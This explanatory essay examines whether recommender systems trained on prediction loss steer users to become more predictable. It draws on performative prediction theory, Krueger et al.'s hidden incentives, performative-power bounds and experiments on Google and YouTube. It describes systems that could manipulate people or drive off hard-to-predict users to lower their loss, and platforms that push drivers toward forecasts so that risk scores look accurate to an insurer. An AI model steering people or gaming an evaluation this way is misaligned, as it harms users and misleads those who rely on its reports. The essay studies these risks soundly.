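# Is the pressure on people to become more predictable weak in practice? Objections and replies

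## What does it mean to say that predictors push people to become more predictable?

A recommender system is software that chooses, from a large stock of videos, posts or products, the few that a person will see next. Many such systems use a predictor, a statistical model that estimates the chance that the person will click on each item, based on what the platform knows about them. Engineers train the model by comparing its forecasts with people's actual clicks and adjusting it to reduce the gap, called the prediction loss. That loss depends on both the model and the people, so it can fall when either changes.

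*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) opens with a recommender that a firm judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first learning and the second steering. If someone watches cooking videos on some evenings and football on others, a model learns when it finds out that she watches football on match days, and steers when it fills her page with cooking until her football habit fades. The loss may fall by the same amount in both cases, and the engineers can't tell from it which one happened.

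This kind of influence is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of collisions and, if it works, prevents the crashes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on such effects, separates the need for accuracy from the wish to influence an outcome, as when doctors predict a disease in order to prevent it. The worry is about influence that nobody asked for but that the training score happens to reward.

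### Russell's claim

The best-known version of the argument, and a much stronger one, comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on AI and its control, he argues that social media already work this way. His example is an algorithm designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the page presents. He says it does this by changing the user, rather than by looking for items the user likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." A predictable user earns the platform more money, because the algorithm can supply items that the user will very likely click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He allows that die-hard centrists may have their own favourite items but finds it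 hard to imagine what those would be. On his account, the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind, and the results include a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

Russell repeated the claim a little more cautiously in his Reith Lectures for the BBC, saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2021).

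Three things must be true for this to work. People's tastes must change in response to what a feed shows them. A user whose tastes have changed must click more than she would if the platform served her original tastes well. And the algorithm must learn this from the data it gets in training.

### Predictable, engaged, persuaded

Russell's algorithm maximises clicks, whereas the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' example maximises accuracy, and a change in people that raises one score may not raise the other. Suppose a user clicks on half of the items in her feed, and the platform has no information that helps it predict which half. The best forecast for each item is 50 percent, and its average squared error is 0.25. If her habits change so that she clicks on 90 percent of items, the best forecast has an error of only 0.09. The error is also 0.09 if she comes to click on only 10 percent.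 Both changes improve accuracy by the same amount, but the second reduces clicks. So a rise in clicks or in hours spent on a platform is not by itself evidence that anyone has become more predictable.

A person's clicks may settle into a routine while her preferences stay the same. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) observe that recommenders predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences, but that people can click mindlessly.

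Persuading people is also different from making them more predictable. A film that talks a voter out of a firm conviction may leave her harder to predict than before. And people can become more predictable without being persuaded of anything. Franklin (2022), in slides for a workshop on AI safety, argues that recommenders make users more alike and more predictable just by offering them a narrow selection, often without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues describe a news outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. A recommender's accuracy can improve as the audience changes, even if no reader changes her mind.

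Predictability also depends on the predictor, because it measures how little uncertainty about a person's behaviour remains for a given predictor with given information. It therefore rises when a platform buys better data about someone, even if she has not changed. To show that a predictor had steered someone, one would have to keep the predictor and its information fixed and find that the person had become easier to predict than she would otherwise have been.

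### Predictions that change their own target

Since 2020, a branch of machine learning theory has modeled steering formally. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. In their model, the source of the data depends on which predictor the firm deploys, whereas standard theory assumes a fixed source. One of their examples is recommendations, which shape preferences and thus consumption.

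They then define two ways a predictor can be good. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if, among all the predictors the firm could deploy, it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, including any effects of steering.

Car navigation shows the difference. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that names the fastest route after a concert, so many drivers take it and it stops being the fastest. As an invented example, suppose a service announces a single travel time for a road. If it announces less than 35 minutes, drivers crowd in and jams come and go, so half of the trips take 20 minutes and half take 40. If it announces 35 minutes or more, enough drivers stay away that every trip takes 28 minutes.

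Announcing 30 minutes is stable because the resulting trips average 30, so retraining on them would produce the same forecast. But each trip misses that forecast by ten minutes, a squared error of 100. Announcing 35 is optimal because its squared error of 49 is the lowest possible, even though the forecast is always seven minutes too high. It is not stable, because retraining on the new data would replace it with 28, which would bring the cars back.

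The gain comes entirely from steering. For the traffic under the 30-minute forecast, a prediction of 35 minutes was less accurate than 30, with a squared error of 125. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly split a predictor's loss into its loss under current conditions and the change in loss from moving people to new conditions. They show that a firm's power over its users sets an upper limit on how much it can gain from steering.

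Ordinary retraining does not search for that gain. In the example it goes from 35 to 28 and then settles at 30, where the jams are. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the optimum is harder to find because one can check stability using data from a single deployed predictor, but to establish optimality one has to know how people would respond to all the others. This is some comfort to anyone worried about steering, but a predictor may have changed people a great deal before it became stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model, even where a different model would have a smaller loss.

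### From incentive to behaviour

A trained system will not necessarily steer people just because steering would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that people often merge when they talk casually about "incentives". An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

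Their example is a recommender that could drive people away. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to get rid of the difficult ones. A myopic learner is rewarded only for the immediate result of each output, so it gains nothing from having an easier audience next month, and the incentive can stay hidden from it. An outer loop, a slower process that compares whole versions of the learner and keeps those with the best results, may reveal the incentive again. Krueger and colleagues produced this effect in toy experiments. Even then, the learner may not pursue the incentive, because it may be too difficult to learn which recommendations drive people away, or because another way of improving the score, such as forecasting more accurately, may raise it more.

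The vocabulary matters because the evidence is easy to misread in either direction. A proof that steering lowers the loss shows only that the incentive is present. A system that shows no steering today may still have an incentive that a different training method would reveal. Krueger and colleagues add that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. For example, a feed can change people even when nothing in its training rewards the change.

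### The challenge from practice

Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), raised the practical objection in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. He reasons that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain in accuracy that the algorithms of the time could get from it would be much smaller than both the noise and the gain from showing people what they are likely to click on given their present tastes.

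In the discussion under the post, he added that changing what someone wants presumably takes prolonged exposure. He thinks a single recommendation is unlikely to set off a very long run of viewing, so the algorithm would probably have to recommend many videos. The clicks on those videos should then affect its reward far more than the videos' effect on the person's later behaviour.

How strong this is depends on how long "later" lasts. Suppose a user clicks on 10 percent of the items that suit her best and 8 percent of items that would gradually change her tastes. Showing her a hundred of the second kind instead of the first loses the platform two clicks. If her click rate then rises to 11 percent, the platform recovers those clicks over the next 200 recommendations and comes out ahead after that. These numbers are made up, and a real shift could be far smaller or wear off. But the example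 shows that Freitas-Groff's argument is strongest for a learner that training credits only with the next click, and weakens as the period of credit grows. One commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had experimented with adjusting its notifications using deep reinforcement learning, a method that can credit actions with later rewards. Flodorner could not tell whether a myopic algorithm would have done just as well.

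Freitas-Groff also sets aside a kind of influence that he finds easy to believe in, which is giving people new information. If an algorithm introduces someone to an unfamiliar YouTube channel, her clicks on the follow-up videos become easier to predict, but she may have only learned that the channel exists, without acquiring a new taste. He reads Russell as claiming, or heavily implying, that algorithms change what people want while their information stays the same. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought there was little difference between changing what people want and changing what they know, and asked which of the two a disagreement over abortion would involve. Either change can lower the prediction loss, but the distinction affects how much harm one sees in the result and probably how difficult the change is to bring about.

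A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation than Russell's for the spread of extreme content. On this account, people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may become more radical as a result and click on more of it, but their becoming predictable is not why the algorithm showed it. Freitas-Groff said he favoured this explanation too. When reallyeli framed the issue as whether the algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", SamClarke replied that intention was irrelevant, because training selects the model that best minimises the loss. If changing users is a good way to do that, training can select a model that changes them, even if the model has nothing one could call a goal.

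SamClarke is right about intention, but reallyeli's question doesn't depend on it. The question is whether training would still pick a model that serves as much extreme content if that content did not make anyone's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, Russell's explanation is doubtful, but his alarm may still be justified, because the feed would be radicalising people even if only as a by-product. The two explanations imply different effects of changing the training horizon. If training favours extreme content only because it gets immediate clicks, a longer horizon need not make the problem worse and a shorter one will not fix it. If training also favours it because it makes people more predictable later, the length of the horizon should matter.

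We would expect a feed full of extreme content under either explanation, so observing one doesn't tell us which is right. reallyeli proposed a test to distinguish them, in which the algorithm chooses between an item with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that makes those who do click more polarised. An algorithm that serves only present tastes should choose the first. Freitas-Groff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender and not another, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. That would measure the effect on people but, as reallyeli noted, would not show why the algorithm had produced it.

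A commenter called nora argued in Russell's defense that if preferences are malleable in this way, and if recommenders are strong enough to detect it, then the pressure is strong. Those who think it is weak in practice have four objections. First, if feeds barely move people, the incentive to steer them is present but slight. Second, a model that gets credit only for immediate results may never be exposed to that incentive. Third, when signals are noisy, a model may fail to separate its own effect on people from everything else that moves them, and so never pursue an incentive that it would have learned from cleaner data. Fourth, users may resist or leave, so that steering fails or loses the platform the clicks it was after. However, if the model is scored purely on accuracy, the departure of the least predictable users would count as an improvement.

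## How much accuracy can a predictor gain by steering people instead of learning about them?

The objection that feeds barely change what people do can be stated precisely. If a firm can change people's behavior only slightly, then steering them can lower its prediction loss only slightly, and the firm does better to spend its effort on learning about them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proves a result of this kind. The paper is mainly about competition policy, and it proposes a measure of a platform's power that doesn't depend on prices or on defining market boundaries. That measure also limits how much accuracy a platform can gain by steering people.

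### How far a firm can move people

Performative power starts from a group of people and some data about each of them, such as whether she clicks on a video. At any given moment the firm has a set of predictors that it could deploy. Each of them would change people's data by some average amount, compared with the data as they stand. Performative power, written P, is the largest of those averages:

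P = maximum over available predictors f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's data as things stand, z_f(u) is what her data would be if the firm deployed f, and dist is the distance measure the investigator chooses. E is an average over chance, since people don't always do the same thing in the same situation.

If the data are 1 for a click and 0 for no click, P is the share of people who would act differently under the most influential predictor available. So P = 0.001 means one person in a thousand. P includes both people who start clicking and people who stop, even if the change makes them harder to predict.

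Hardt and colleagues also study what raises P, using a model in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision from an algorithm, as long as the benefit is worth the effort. If everyone faces the same threshold, only people close enough to reach it change. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can move each one as far as that person is willing to go, so full personalisation gives the firm as much power as the model allows. Competition and outside options reduce that power. The model fits people trying to satisfy a rule better than it fits people watching videos, but video feeds are also personalised, which is a reason not to assume that P is small for them.

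### A ceiling on the gain

As the traffic example showed, a firm can't find the gains from steering in its current data alone, because it also has to know something about how people respond. Hardt and colleagues mention randomised experiments, explicit models of the response, and A/B tests as ways to learn this. In an A/B test, a firm shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Digital platforms do run these tests, so a firm could pick up some of the gains from steering without intending to, by keeping whichever version did better.

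Proposition 1 of *Performative Power* compares two predictors. One is the product of ordinary supervised learning: it has the lowest loss on data that some earlier predictor brought about. The other is the performatively optimal predictor, which takes full advantage of steering. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Then, with each predictor judged on the data it brings about itself,

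loss of the learned predictor ≤ loss of the optimal predictor + 4LP

The proof compares the learned predictor's loss with the optimal predictor's loss when each is deployed. Every available predictor leaves the data within P of where they are now, so the data under any two predictors are at most 2P apart. Deploying the learned predictor can therefore raise its loss by at most 2LP above its loss on the training data. On the training data, its loss is no higher than that of any other available predictor, including the optimal one. The optimal predictor's loss on the training data is at most 2LP above its loss when deployed. Together, these steps show that the learned predictor's loss when deployed is at most 4LP above the optimal predictor's. If the training data come from the current predictor, each distance is at most P instead of 2P, and the cap falls to 2LP.

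Suppose outcomes and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and only the outcome moves. The loss then changes at most twice as fast as the outcome, so L = 2. With P = 0.001, steering can lower the loss by at most 4 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.008. With P = 0.19, the effect that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured in an experiment on search rankings, the cap is 1.52. Squared error can't exceed 1 here, so this cap doesn't rule out any possible reduction in loss.

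For a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, L is only 1, because the squared errors for a click and for no click never differ by more than 1. The second cap then falls to 0.76, still three times the error of always forecasting 50 percent. If deployment also changes the information the predictor uses, such as the length or description of a video, L can be much larger, because a small change in that information may change the forecast a lot.

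When P is small, the learned and optimal predictors may also have to be similar. Hardt and colleagues show this for losses that curve steeply enough as the predictor's settings change. For a single forecast applied to everyone and scored by squared error, the learned and optimal forecasts differ by at most 0.09 by their formula when P = 0.001 and L = 2.

### When people do what the forecast says

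*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs a case at the other extreme, where outcomes follow forecasts almost exactly. If the firm forecasts a probability of 50 percent or less, the event's actual probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast. If it forecasts more than 50 percent, the actual probability is one point lower. A forecast of 50 percent has a squared error of 0.25, about the worst possible. A forecast of 0 or 100 percent has an error of only 0.01, because it comes true 99 times in 100. Steering can therefore remove 96 percent of the error here, by changing what about half of the people do.

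Standard checks on a predictor can miss this opportunity completely. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the event happens 70 percent of the time when it forecasts 70 percent. Perdomo describes a predictor that switches at random between 50 percent and a forecast very slightly above it. The event happens 51 percent of the time after the first forecast and about 49 percent after the second, so forecasts and outcomes agree on average. Moving the two forecasts closer together can make the predictor's error arbitrarily small on every calibration test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically, but its loss stays at about 0.25. An analyst who looked only at the predictor's record would find no fault and no sign that the forecasts had influenced anyone.

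So even a firm with enormous influence won't necessarily use it to improve accuracy. The two best forecasts in this case are also equally accurate but have opposite effects. If the event is a click, one makes nearly everyone click and the other makes nearly everyone stop clicking.

### What two percentage points are worth

A simple example helps show how much accuracy steering can add. Suppose people click with probability p, and the platform has no information that distinguishes one occasion from another. Its best forecast is p. The squared error is (1 − p)² when someone clicks, which happens with probability p, and p² when they don't, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average is p(1 − p), and no forecaster with the same information can do better. This unavoidable error peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

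| Change | Loss before | Loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 50 to 52 percent | 0.2500 | 0.2496 | 0.0004 |
| The platform discovers that half click at 30 percent and half at 70 | 0.2500 | 0.2100 | 0.0400 |
| Everyone moves from 10 to 8 percent | 0.0900 | 0.0736 | 0.0164 |
| The platform discovers that half click at 5 percent and half at 15 | 0.0900 | 0.0875 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone moves from 10 to 12 percent | 0.0900 | 0.1056 | −0.0156 |

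At even odds, learning reduces error a hundred times as much as steering, but this compares a push of 2 points with differences of 20 points from the average. Discovering that half of the people are d above the average and half are d below it reduces error by d², as does pushing everyone d away from even odds. Learning reduces error more in the first two rows because people differ by much more than the platform can move them. That seems a safe assumption for a single recommendation, but less safe for years of them.

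The comparison changes when clicks are rarer. Moving everyone's click probability from p to p + d reduces the predictor's error by d² − d(1 − 2p). The second term is zero at even odds, but it accounts for nearly all of the reduction when the probability falls from 10 percent to 8. That fall reduces error more than six times as much as learning that half of the people click 5 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent.

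This weakens Freitas-Groff's expectation that changing people would always add much less accuracy than learning their present tastes, but doesn't overturn it. A fall in the click rate from 10 to 8 percent removes a fifth of all clicks, which is a large effect for a change of predictor. Learning can also still add more accuracy than steering at low click rates if people differ enough. For example, if a tenth of people always click and the rest never do, learning which people click removes the whole loss of 0.09.

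The example also shows that the ceiling is crude, because it reflects how many people change but not where they started or which way they went, and the saving depends on both. In each of the steering rows, two people in a hundred change what they do. If that is the most the firm can achieve, P = 0.02 and the ceiling, with L = 1, is 0.08. The actual saving is 0.0164 when the rate falls from 10 to 8 percent and 0.0004 when it rises from 50 to 52 percent.

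### Predictable users who don't click

The last row of the table is a problem for Russell's argument. When people click on fewer than half of the items they see, getting them to click a little more makes a platform's predictions less accurate, while getting them to click less makes the predictions more accurate. Actual click rates can be far below half. Hardt and colleagues cite a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who estimated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing. The average click rate in the second slot was about 0.023, so the move raises clicks by about a fifth. If we treat these rates as everyone's p, the move also raises the unavoidable loss by about a fifth, making predictions less accurate.

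Russell's link between clicks and predictability depends on there being items that a predictable user will very likely click on, and for some predictable users there are none. Someone who clicks on 90 percent of cooking videos and 10 percent of everything else is easy to predict on every item, and the platform can get a 90 percent click rate by showing her only cooking videos. Someone who clicks on 10 percent of everything is just as predictable but earns the platform very little.

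Maximising clicks therefore rewards an algorithm for creating strong tastes that it can serve. These tastes make people more predictable only once the chance of a click is high enough. Raising someone's click rate from 2 to 3 percent gets more clicks but makes them harder to forecast. Russell's warning about extreme politics could still be right as a claim about what gets clicks, since a committed partisan may click on almost anything that supports her side. But finding that people had become more predictable would not be enough to confirm that claim.

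Hardt and colleagues describe platforms steering people towards behaviour that is "easier to predict and monetize", and their two examples show why predictability and profitability should be considered separately. A platform could reward video makers for consistency so that it can better predict how popular their videos will be. It could also recommend addictive content to keep people watching. Rewarding consistency plausibly improves accuracy, but recommending addictive content increases viewing and may not improve accuracy at all.

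Accuracy and revenue can conflict within a firm. Suppose the firm trains its predictor on accuracy but chooses between versions by comparing revenue. A version that gained accuracy by boring people, so that they clicked less, would do well in training but badly in the comparison. When click rates are low, this gives some protection against steering for accuracy, but none against steering for clicks.

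### Pushing people towards the forecast

A platform that sells its forecasts has more reason to want accuracy for its own sake. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, work out what such a platform could gain by pushing people towards what it has predicted. They imagine a ride-sharing or social media company that wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The two sides agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The company trains a model on old data, picks a sample of drivers and forecasts each one's app use a week ahead. During that week it varies the notifications it sends to move each driver's app use towards the forecast. The insurer then compares the forecasts with what the drivers did and decides whether to buy.

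A reinforcement learning system could choose the notifications to minimise the gap between forecast and behaviour. The forecast would stay fixed while this second system influences the drivers, whereas in the traffic example, announcing the forecast changed people's behaviour.

Statisticians usually split the expected squared error, for people with given features, into three parts:

error without pushing = noise + bias² + variance

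Noise is the variation among people whom the model can't tell apart. Bias is the gap between what such people do on average and what the model forecasts on average. Variance is how much the forecast would change if the engineers had trained the model on a different sample. Shmueli and Tafti show that pushing people changes the first two parts:

error with pushing = new noise + (push + bias)² + variance

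The push is the average change the platform causes in these people's behaviour. In an invented example, drivers use the app for 30 percent of their driving time, while the model forecasts 40 percent on average. The bias (behaviour minus forecast) is −10. If the noise is 25 and the variance is 4, the expected error is 25 + (−10)² + 4 = 129. Notifications that raise app use by 10 points cancel the bias and reduce the error to 29. If they also make the drivers more alike, so that the noise falls to 9, the error is 13. A push of 20 points, with the noise still at 25, would overshoot and leave the error at 129.

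Steering and learning can both reduce bias, so a better model leaves less for a push to correct. Shmueli and Tafti conclude that a platform with accurate forecasts needs less behaviour modification. Pushing people doesn't reduce variance, and a model trained on too little data may push them erratically. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce noise, so a platform that has already learned all it can from its data can improve only by finding new kinds of information about people or by making them vary less. The argument that learning improves accuracy more than steering does is therefore strongest for a platform that still has a lot to learn.

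Shmueli and Tafti derive their formula for outcomes on a continuous scale and leave yes-or-no outcomes to later work, but they expect a platform would push people towards whichever outcome it considers more likely. For an item with a 10 percent chance of a click, that means pushing people not to click, as in the example above.

They warn that this kind of accuracy may not last once the customer uses the scores. After the sale, the insurer receives scores for drivers outside the sample, whom nobody has pushed. With the numbers above, its error would be 129 instead of 13, and it could not have predicted this from the demonstration without knowing the push, the bias and the change in noise. Its own A/B test would probably not reveal the pushing either, since random assignment would spread the pushed drivers evenly over both groups. If the platform kept pushing after the sale, the scores might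 stay accurate, but drivers with high risk scores would then be driving more dangerously because of their scores.

Shmueli and Tafti are analysing a possibility, and they say that they don't aim to offer new evidence. They do call the strategy "likely to occur", because platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning to personalise what people see. Their examples include systems at Facebook, LinkedIn and elsewhere that choose notifications, advertisements or news. These examples show that platforms have the tools, but the paper doesn't show that any of the systems is used to make people match an earlier forecast. The paper also quotes Russell's passage on predictable users, so it can't count as independent support for him.

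### What P can and cannot settle

If P is low enough, a firm can gain only a trivial amount of accuracy by steering people, whatever it wants and however clever its algorithm is. This limit applies only to the actions and the period used to calculate P. Hardt and colleagues define P for actions at a single point in time, and leave open how best to choose the actions, the people and the data in a given market. P may be small if the firm can only swap the top two items and the data record the next click. The same firm may have a much larger P if it can redesign the whole feed and the data record what people watch a year later.

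How low P must be for the gain to be negligible also depends on the firm's starting loss. For clicks, P = 0.001 caps the gain at 0.004. This is less than 2 percent of the unavoidable loss when people click half of the time, but about a fifth of it when they click on 2 percent of items. The cap alone therefore doesn't show that the gain is negligible in the second case. The real gain there would be smaller than the cap, since lowering the click rate from 2 to 1.9 percent cuts the loss by about 5 percent.

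A high P proves much less than a low one. In their later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the bound may not be tight for every loss function. They also say that a firm with no performative power can only optimise against current conditions, while a firm with some power can gain from changing them. Whether it can gain accuracy depends on which direction it can move people. A platform that can raise click rates from 10 to 12 percent, but can't lower them, has power over its users but can't use it to gain accuracy. Even where a gain is available, the firm may never look for it, or its training method may never find it.

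It is also hard to show by experiment that P is low, because P is a maximum over everything the firm could deploy. An experiment that tries one change can show that P is at least as large as the effect it finds, but not that P is no larger. Hardt and colleagues conclude from the advertising study that P is at least 0.0048, assuming the advertisements one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on. The cap on steering requires an upper bound on P. Someone who argues from small measured effects that steering can't gain the firm much is therefore assuming that the experimenters tried something close to the most influential change the firm could make.

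## How far do deployed recommendation and ranking systems move people?

Experiments that change what people see on search engines, video sites and social media have found much larger effects on what people click than on what they think. Reordering a page of search results redirects many of the clicks on that page. Changing someone's recommendations for half an hour, or their feed for weeks, usually has little or no detectable effect on their political opinions. The large effect on clicks refutes the broad claim that platforms barely influence what people do, but it doesn't refute Freitas-Groff's objection, which is about lasting changes in what people want.

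### Clicks on a search page

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the page, often by several places, and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. Google appealed, disputing, among other things, the methods behind the Commission's figures.

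The researchers couldn't change Google's ranking, so they wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that changed what people saw of it. The extension hid each page of results as it loaded, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and then revealed the page. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. For comparison, the extension left some pages in Google's order. On others it swapped two of the top three ordinary results or removed the shopping boxes, sometimes along with the advertisements. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension. After dropping each person's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, about 99 percent of them on Google.

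Google's top result had a click rate of 43 percent in its usual place and 24 percent when the extension moved it down to second, a loss of 44 percent of its clicks. Participants in a trial round gave no sign of having noticed the swap. When the top result moved down two places, its click rate fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of well over half of its clicks. The second result lost 39 percent of its clicks when it moved down to third.

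Larger changes to the page had larger effects. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the box alone took 23 percent of the top result's clicks, and the box and advertisements together took 44 percent. Moving the result down one place as well raised the loss to 66 percent. The extension could only hide or reorder things, so these figures come from comparing full pages with pages where it had hidden the extras. Searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2 percent of the total, so the 66 percent figure doesn't describe an ordinary search.

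Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all of these rankings are therefore close to performatively stable, since a system retrained on the clicks would keep the same order. But people didn't follow the order blindly. Google's top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when the extension moved one of them there.

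The researchers contacted the 85 participants personally or by email, and such a convenience sample can't represent everyone who uses Google. However, the Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size for a two-place shift in the United Kingdom. The researchers also deliberately kept their changes small because people notice when results get worse. A similar test on Bing during the Commission's case had to stop after a week for that reason. The 19-point drop is therefore best read as a lower bound on Google's performative power over these clicks.

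None of this required anyone's preferences to change. Someone looking for a train timetable may click on the first plausible link and never think about it again. To treat each search as a separate trial, the researchers had to assume that the arrangement of one page doesn't alter how a person responds to the next, so the experiment can't show whether rankings form habits. But a system scored on the next click during training can influence its score without forming habits, because it controls a good part of the outcome by choosing the order of the links.

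### Videos and opinions

Opinions seem much harder to move. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people. The first three used a site they had built to look and work like YouTube. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, then visited the site about a week later and saw a first video on the same issue. They chose each later video from four recommendations, for up to five videos, and then answered the questions again.

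The researchers took the videos and recommendations from YouTube and changed the mix of recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video before them in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. Participants with liberal or conservative views started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

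The slant changed what people watched. Liberals with slanted recommendations chose a larger share of liberal videos than liberals with balanced ones, by 6 percentage points. Among conservatives, slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos by 12 points. Choosing at random from the different menus would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so people watched more of one side because the site offered them more of it. Slanted recommendations also affected how long some people stayed. In one study, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner. Both changes are large for sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

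Liu and colleagues measured opinions by averaging each person's answers into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. Depending on the study, their samples were large enough to reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. For most groups, they could not distinguish the effect of slanted recommendations from zero. The two exceptions were in the third study, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. If 16 percent of people moved up one step on every five-point question, the average score would rise by 0.04.

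The first video had a small effect on these answers, even within 23 minutes. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The survey could therefore detect persuasion, and the choice of algorithm mostly had no detectable additional effect.

These experiments also come close to directly testing whether watching something creates a taste for more of it. Moderates with balanced recommendations always chose from two videos on each side, whichever video they had started with. If a conservative video had given them a taste for conservative videos, they should have picked more of them, but the researchers found no sign that they did. However, one video is very little exposure, and Freitas-Groff himself assumes that changing what someone wants takes much longer.

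The two versions also differed by only one video in each menu of four, which people could ignore. The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment that removed choice. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The rising extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's opinions, although moderates again moved modestly towards the side the videos took. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new in this single session. Freitas-Groff had set this kind of influence apart as easy to believe in, but people who watched the increasingly extreme series didn't report learning more than the others.

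Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of unusually susceptible people. Unlike YouTube's, their recommendations didn't take into account what each participant had watched in the past. They also chose two prominent political issues, and opinions on less familiar ones may be easier to change. However, their 23-minute exposure was long for the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found clear effects.

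They also had trouble recruiting enough people for such time-consuming studies, and suspect they were close to the limit of the available pool. They conclude that if algorithms' effects on polarisation are smaller than they could detect, it may be difficult ever to identify them under controlled conditions. Their failure to find an effect is therefore weaker evidence that platforms have none to exploit, because a platform can compare millions of users while a university can recruit only a few thousand.

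Liu and colleagues report a similar outcome from Haroon and colleagues' experiment with news recommendations, which followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and tested nudges towards balanced news. People watched more balanced news, and their viewing became less ideologically imbalanced, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

### Viewers with strong tastes

Russell's argument is partly about people who already watch a lot of extreme content, and average effects on volunteers are weak evidence about them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much of such people's viewing comes from YouTube's recommendations. They used automated accounts (bots) that copied the viewing of real people from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users.

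For each of 125 viewers, four bots watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed the recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random. If the recommendations had been pulling viewers towards partisan content, the bots that followed them should have watched more partisan videos than the bot that copied the person.

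Bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than real users chose. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content the person had watched. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap for someone with no such history was 0.016 for random sidebar picks, 0.029 for the top suggestion and 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. These figures can't be converted into a percentage of partisan viewing caused by recommendations, because recommendations reduced it on average. The bots' viewing also didn't become more extreme over time.

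In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to copying a moderate one. The researchers measured the "forgetting time", the number of videos it takes for recommendations to stop reflecting the earlier viewing. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos for both groups of bots. The homepage became neutral on average after a similar number, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

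YouTube's suggestions seem to follow the viewer's interests. When someone loses interest in partisan videos, the sidebar soon stops suggesting them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular accounts of algorithms manipulating people on a large scale are overstated, and their study is good evidence of this for YouTube's recommendations in early 2023.

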